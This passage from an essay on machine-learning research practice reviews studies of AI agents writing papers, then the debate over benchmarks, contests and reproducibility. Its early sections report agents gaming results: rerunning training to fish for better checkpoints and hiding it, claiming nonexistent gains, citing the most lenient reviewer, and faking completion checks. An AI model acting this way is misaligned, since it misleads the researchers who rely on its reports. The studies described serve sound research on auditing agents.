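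A reader of the finished paper can hardly detect any of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model check projects for faults. Half the projects had one, and some of the faults were planted. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and logs it was right 74% of the time, although it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports later figures from the same research, 54% with the paper alone and 82% with the code and logs.

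The two systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date. The selection fault came from the systems' design, which gave the test scores to the part that chose the experiment. A better language model in the same design would still have access to those scores.

### Fishing for a better score

A year later, much stronger models also took advantage of luck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method better than a strong baseline. The experiment compared their results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

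Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, so at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline, although its write-up claimed that it did.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

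This was a single task, and the agents' results were compared against a high standard. The human method was published because it worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method in the same time would presumably also fall short of it. The inflated write-ups are more worrying, because anyone who relied on them would have recorded two wins, one of them for a method that did nothing useful.

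### What the original authors thought

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that a score could not settle, each taken from an unpublished NeurIPS submission. One was about the structure of the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model for data in tables could detect that new data differed from its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use on each question, plus computing time for the experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results.

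Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all the engineering, with little human help beyond a software repair, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer complained that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal would.

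Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. They also spent less than half their budgets for model use. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

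The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so the problems were not specific to one model.

### 135 papers, 114 with integrity defects

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, measured how often agents' papers depart from the work they report. The researchers asked scientists for 15 ideas that would extend the scientists' own papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Nine agents each pursued all 15, with detailed instructions on what to deliver. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then compared the 135 resulting papers with their code and records.

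None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed at least one integrity check. A paper could have several of these defects:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Claims of completed work are false | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 |
| Baseline results misreported | 15 |
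| Fixed numbers presented as computed | 2 |

Many human-written papers might fail a check this strict, since AuditOwl found code that produced every traced result for only 8% of the papers in its NeurIPS sample. About half of the 15 projects also had no single score to improve, so the study provides little evidence of how often agents report a false win.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A misplaced number can still make a system appear to beat a baseline, for instance if the baseline's row holds the score from its worst run. The researchers also had another company's model judge 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, so the figure of 114 depends partly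 on the judge.

### Running the checks that people skip

Agents could also make these papers more reliable. They can repeat an experiment with ten seeds, tune an old method overnight or build a strong new baseline. An agent's logs can record every failed attempt, which readers of papers written by people almost never see. An auditor could then count the trials behind a win and correct the result for their number.

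The best evidence that agents do such checks comes from Kirgis and colleagues. One of their two agents trained a rival method with the same budget as its own and dropped its main claim when the result overturned it. It also repeated a negative finding on several sizes of one model and on a model from another family. The second agent got a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion, checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results. In contrast, agents at Epoch AI that had a number to beat concealed their reruns. The models were also different, so the target may not fully explain the difference in behavior.

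The developers of FARS also collected 282 reviews in which people compared its papers with their code and logs. *FARS* (2026) reports that the system's papers included untraceable numbers and references to papers that don't exist, but also a negative result that reviewers rewarded. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an automatic audit that reruns the submitted program and compares its score with the one in the paper. This would catch a false number but not a neglected baseline.

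In the study by Lee and colleagues, instructions alone did not make agents careful. The agents were told to provide records such as training logs for each seed and a plan written before the evaluation, but 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants under two conditions but scheduled them under only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished when four planned runs were missing.

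Newer models did much better on integrity. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the individual checks, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 90%. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% and had no integrity defects in 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the other company's model ranked the developers in the same order, which is some reassurance about the judging.

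## The dispute over whether benchmark results add up to knowledge

Many papers that claim to beat other systems are weak evidence for their claims, whether people or agents write them. Yet computers translate, transcribe speech and label photographs far better than they did in 1966, and for much of that time researchers measured their work with benchmarks. Some people conclude that researchers learn from the papers as a group, even if they learn little from each one. Others think researchers have become very good at raising scores without finding out why the scores rise.

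### Shared data, shared code and a score to beat

The statistician David Donoho makes perhaps the most ambitious case for the first view in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He attributes machine learning's rapid progress to three practices that came together in the 2010s: researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete for the best score on a common task. Others can then repeat a new result within minutes, change one thing and publish the new version. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". He considers the papers themselves less important, describing them as "highly stereotyped press releases" for the code and data.

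Donoho thinks a field needs all three practices:

| Missing practice | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | Nobody has defined a task to improve on | Open-ended exploration of data |
| Shared code | Teams cannot build on one another's programs | The Netflix Prize |
| Shared data | Teams have no common dataset | Clinical research on patients |

Shared data can show whether a method's accuracy holds up on other samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes an early case. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Laboratories, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punched cards. Until then, groups working on handwriting had tested their programs only on their own samples, and one group had reported an accuracy of 78.4%. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated that group's method on the new characters,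 it scored 19.6%. The new handwriting may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the first figure was wrong, but it does show that the figure was a poor guide to how the method would do on other people's handwriting. Highleyman then mailed the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage. The cards became the standard test, although he had called them "incomplete" and "temporary".

Benjamin Recht, who helped to rebuild the ImageNet test, writes in *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) that machine learning has "no foundation beyond evaluation". In his account, a successful paper shows that a method can predict one thing from another, and readers believe it because they can get the data and the code. One of his examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which did so well in a contest that people declared the problem solved.

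On this view, a benchmark result shows that something can be done, so some of the usual objections do not apply. A badly tuned baseline invalidates the claim that a new method is better than an old one, but not the finding that a program named the right bird in 91.4% of the photographs. Contamination, where test data appears in the training data, is more serious because the program may only have remembered the answers.

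Donoho's larger claim, that the three practices explain the field's speed, is harder to support. He relies mainly on decades of personal experience and does not measure how fast different fields improve. By his own estimate, the world's computing capacity also grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared. The contest that AlphaFold won began in 1994, and results improved gradually until DeepMind entered with what Donoho calls "overwhelming computational resources". The contest let everyone see the jump, but it had existed for decades, so it cannot by itself explain the jump's timing.

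Results also remain hard to reproduce. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists the 16 replies that a journal published with Donoho's essay in 2024. Lorena Barba's is titled "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction". A later test by Salunkhe and colleagues supports that title. Even when authors had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced only 14 of 34 results.

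### How weak papers could add up

Simple arithmetic illustrates the argument that the community learns what single papers cannot show. In the first invented example about the value of a win, 690 of 1,000 new methods won, but only 270 of the winners, or 39%, were better than the methods they replaced. Suppose that other teams try every winner in their own systems and keep it if their scores rise. If they keep 80% of the better methods and 10% of the rest, they end up with 216 better methods and 42 others, which raises the share of better methods from 39% to 84%. A second round with different teams would raise it to 98%.

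This works only if other teams reuse the winning methods and drop the ones that don't help. If they keep good and bad methods equally often, the share of good ones stays at 39% after any number of rounds. Teams also have to try enough of the winners. If they try only one in ten, chosen at random, the methods they keep will be just as reliable, but nobody will have tried 243 of the 270 better ones.

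In some well-known cases, the field adopted the methods that worked. Within a year of AlexNet's win, most ImageNet competitors had switched to the same kind of network. Dozens of proposed changes to the transformer were not widely adopted and later failed to help when tested in other code, while two that did help became standard. But in recommender systems, a neural network that lost to simple methods became a popular baseline, and in text retrieval, Armstrong and colleagues found no upward trend in results over ten years of reported gains.

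Donoho's account of how scientists adopted Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, is less reassuring than he seems to intend. He was working with a biologist when the program began to spread, and at first they questioned whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist said that nobody would take their data seriously unless they presented it with Seurat. Donoho studied the competing programs and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to use, "almost divorced from other considerations". If convenience decides what people adopt, sharing code makes a field change its methods faster without making it choose better ones.

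He does not claim that contests are enough. He accepts that a winning method may be a set of random adjustments that won by chance, and he relies heavily on critical review by the community to find the important advances. Such review brings researchers little reward, a problem that *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* aims to address.

### What competition leaves out

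Even a field that selects well can select for too few things. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to trace the history of AI research. An "epistemic monoculture" is their term for a field with one dominant way of producing and judging knowledge. They credit the present approach of building ever-larger neural networks with great achievements, but argue that it has also kept the field from overcoming old problems, such as programs that nobody can explain, harm to people and heavy energy use.

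*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts benchmarking with how most sciences reach agreement. Researchers in those sciences slowly form a view of a piece of work through peer review and citation, weighing several qualities at once. A benchmark evaluates work immediately, but only on the quality it measures.

It is hard to test whether benchmarks caused the narrowing, because no version of AI research developed without them for comparison. Donoho defends contests but offers some support for the idea. He thinks deep learning's dominance was partly an accident of who entered the ImageNet contest in 2012, and cites later work in which a more explainable design matched AlexNet's gain. He suggests that if someone had entered that design that year, it might have drawn the money and attention instead. But its builders already knew what score was possible, so their success does not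 show that anyone could have built it in 2012.

Orr and Kang compare benchmarking to a sport. Standard courts and rules make a basketball game in Toronto comparable with one in New Orleans, but they also determine what counts as playing well. Their main example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part.

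A team won the Netflix Prize in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. The company had also begun streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people watched, paused and abandoned, so it had less need to predict their star ratings.

In Donoho's table, this contest's fault is that the teams did not share their code. Sharing it might have taught other researchers more, but it would not have made 104 algorithms practical to run or stopped Netflix's business from changing. Those problems came from the target, so a contest with open code can have them too. Still, the prize showed that a 10% improvement was possible, which nobody knew in 2006.

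### Experiments built around an idea

Some critics want a different kind of experiment. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that researchers start from a claim about how learning systems work, derive a visible pattern, or "signature", that should appear if the claim is true, and design an experiment to look for it.

One of the paper's examples is mixup, a training method from 2018. It blends pairs of training examples, so a program might get a picture that is 70% wren and 30% robin, with a label in the same proportions. A benchmark paper would report whether accuracy rises. The steps that Diaz-Rodriguez proposes lead to other measurements:

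1. **The idea:** Training on blends makes a program's answers change smoothly between one example and the next.
2. **The signature:** As a picture of a wren turns gradually into a robin, the program's score for "robin" should rise in roughly a straight line. The program should also memorise fewer wrong labels.
3. **The experiment:** Measure the scores along many such paths, then put wrong labels in the training data and see how many the program learns.

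If mixup raised accuracy but the network's outputs did not change linearly between training examples, the method would still be useful, but the explanation given for it would be in doubt. A results table cannot distinguish this case from one in which the explanation holds. The batch normalization paper offered no comparable prediction by which to test its explanation. Testing such predictions is close to the controlled experiments that Hooker wanted in 1995, and it takes less computing than setting a record, since a small network is often enough to show a pattern.

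Diaz-Rodriguez discusses the objection that researchers can tune such an experiment, perhaps without noticing, until it confirms the explanation they prefer, and that a benchmark score is harder to distort. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that these experiments can be at least as rigorous if researchers state the signatures clearly and include negative controls, which are cases where the pattern should not appear.

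An invented study in the same paper shows why that answer is not quite enough. It tests the idea that attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, makes a language model stick more closely to a topic as its prompt gets longer. The expected signature is a rising similarity between the prompt and the model's text. The control, a simple network without attention, shows no rise. But a simple network may write so badly that its text resembles no prompt at all, and it would then show no rise even if attention had nothing to do with the effect. Diaz-Rodriguez also treats dips in the curve as noise and thinks reviewers should not demand that authors try other measures of similarity. An author who can choose the measure and excuse the dips has much the same freedom as one who chooses which datasets to report.

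### Where the gains in language models came from

Progress in language models gives a way to check both sides, though benchmark records are a poor guide to it, because a company can set a record by spending more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the computation behind language models grew by about seven orders of magnitude in ten years. To separate ideas from spending, they ask how much computation a newer method saves:

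compute-equivalent gain = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs for the same performance

If the old method needs 100 units and the new one 20, the gain is 5. An earlier study, by Ho and colleagues, had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas it came from:

1. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time, such as newer ways to rescale its signals or to encode the order of words. Most were worth a factor of less than 2.
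2. They measured all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the older design that Melis and colleagues had tuned so successfully. The total gain was 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.
3. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. For a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. For a better level, it needed 29 times as much.
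4. They extended these trends to a training budget of about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which is where the general trend among notable models stood in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at that budget |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| A better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

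Gains multiply, so it is fairest to divide them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two rows account for 88% of the total. By this measure, most of the progress came from a few large changes rather than from the many small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a very long way. The largest network in their experiments had 29 million adjustable values, and the 2023 computing budget was enormously larger than any they used. The two big changes still made up more than half of the total when they varied the key trend by 25% in either direction. They did no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than the table suggests. They acknowledge that unequal tuning is a risk here too. Researchers spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and hardly any time on enlarging LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total of 22,000 is also uncertain, because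 another researcher has argued that it may be about ten times too high.

If the result is roughly right, it is a problem for the view that each paper adds a little knowledge. Small gains overlapped when researchers combined them, much as Armstrong and colleagues had found in text retrieval. But the result also helps defenders of benchmarks. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the most valuable idea of the period, claimed records on translation benchmarks. A defender can say that one such paper justifies thousands of forgettable wins.

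The gain of 3.7 in the second row, by contrast, came from measuring a relationship, getting it wrong and correcting it, which is close to what the critics ask for. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured how performance depends on a network's size and the amount of training text, and advised developers to increase the text more slowly than the size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the first group's mistake partly to its use of small networks and its failure to count some of the values in them. This explanation of the gain assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

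The experiments also show how a benchmark can make a good method look weak. In the extrapolation, a tenfold larger budget roughly doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so a test at one small size would have badly undervalued the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse in small networks and better in large ones. Researchers would lose those methods if they dropped everything that didn't win early. Authors could reduce this risk by reporting scores at several sizes, just as Dodge and colleagues wanted them to report scores at several tuning budgets.

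The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of these networks grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but it does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is always about twice as high.

### Contests with fresh questions

Static benchmarks also make it hard for results to accumulate, because a model may have been trained on last year's test. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that researchers should assume a test has leaked as soon as someone puts it online or sends it to a company's model. They recommend contests in which many teams get new questions at the same time. All but one of them worked at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs such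 contests, and the other worked on the paper there.

Their best examples use answers that did not exist when the teams built their programs. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted programs for three months and then tested them on software bugs that people had reported in the meantime.

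Contests go wrong too, and Sculley and colleagues give examples from Kaggle's own history. In one contest, teams had to find artificial alien signals hidden in real recordings from a radio telescope. The organisers had processed the files sorted by correct answer, so a program could get the answer from a file's time stamp. The artificial signals also had a different numerical precision from the recordings, which gave them away. With thousands of competitors looking for any advantage, someone usually finds such a fault quickly, whereas a fault in an ordinary benchmark may last for years.

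Like the DARPA speech tests, a contest of this kind has each team tune its own program and records the losers. Sculley and colleagues want researchers to combine results across many contests, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and say that such studies are very rare in machine learning. Published papers are poor material for this kind of study because they leave out most losses. Rankings from hundreds of contests could show, for example, which kinds of method tend to win on which kinds of data.

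A contest's winning system may still be useless, as it was at Netflix. In another contest, teams made a 25% improvement in four weeks in predicting how quickly the RNA in vaccines breaks down. The organisers then confirmed that the programs also worked on much longer molecules. That check made the result useful to people outside the contest, and most benchmark papers do not include one.

### Knowing what works and knowing why

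Much of the dispute comes from using the word "knowledge" for two things. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes operational rigour, which is about making systems perform reliably, from epistemic rigour, which is about scientific understanding. A biologist who uses AlphaFold needs to know how often its predicted shapes are right, and tests on new proteins can supply this engineering knowledge. But accurate predictions do not explain how a chain of amino acids folds into its shape.

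Recht and Diaz-Rodriguez disagree less than they seem to. A field can advance by demonstrating what can be predicted, as Recht describes, even if those demonstrations leave the mechanism unknown, as Diaz-Rodriguez complains. They do disagree about engineering, where Diaz-Rodriguez thinks lasting progress also depends on understanding mechanisms. The history of language models only partly supports this view. Developers corrected the balance between network size and the amount of training text by studying how performance depends on each, but the transformer spread while researchers were still arguing about why it worked so well.

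Donoho agrees with Koch and Peterson on much of the history but draws the opposite advice from it. He wants other sciences to adopt shared contests, while they warn of what happened to the field that relied on such contests most. The distinction does not resolve this disagreement, which is about how many kinds of work a field should reward. The three practices do not force a field to judge everything by one score, but the field that adopted them most fully came close to doing so.

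A sharper conflict, within engineering itself, is over whether to publish the test data. Donoho wants everyone to have the data, so that anyone can repeat a result. Sculley and colleagues think that publishing a test makes it unreliable for language models, and they would give up reproducibility to keep the test sound if they had to choose. The evidence favours Donoho for the image classifiers of the 2010s, whose rankings held up after years of public reuse of the test data, but the leaked benchmarks of 2026 support Sculley and colleagues for models that train on much of the web. Organisers can partly satisfy both sides by publishing each set of questions after the contest and writing new ones for the next.

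The distinction does not justify benchmark papers in general. In text retrieval, they often failed even to record what works, which is the value a defender might still claim for them after conceding that they explain little.
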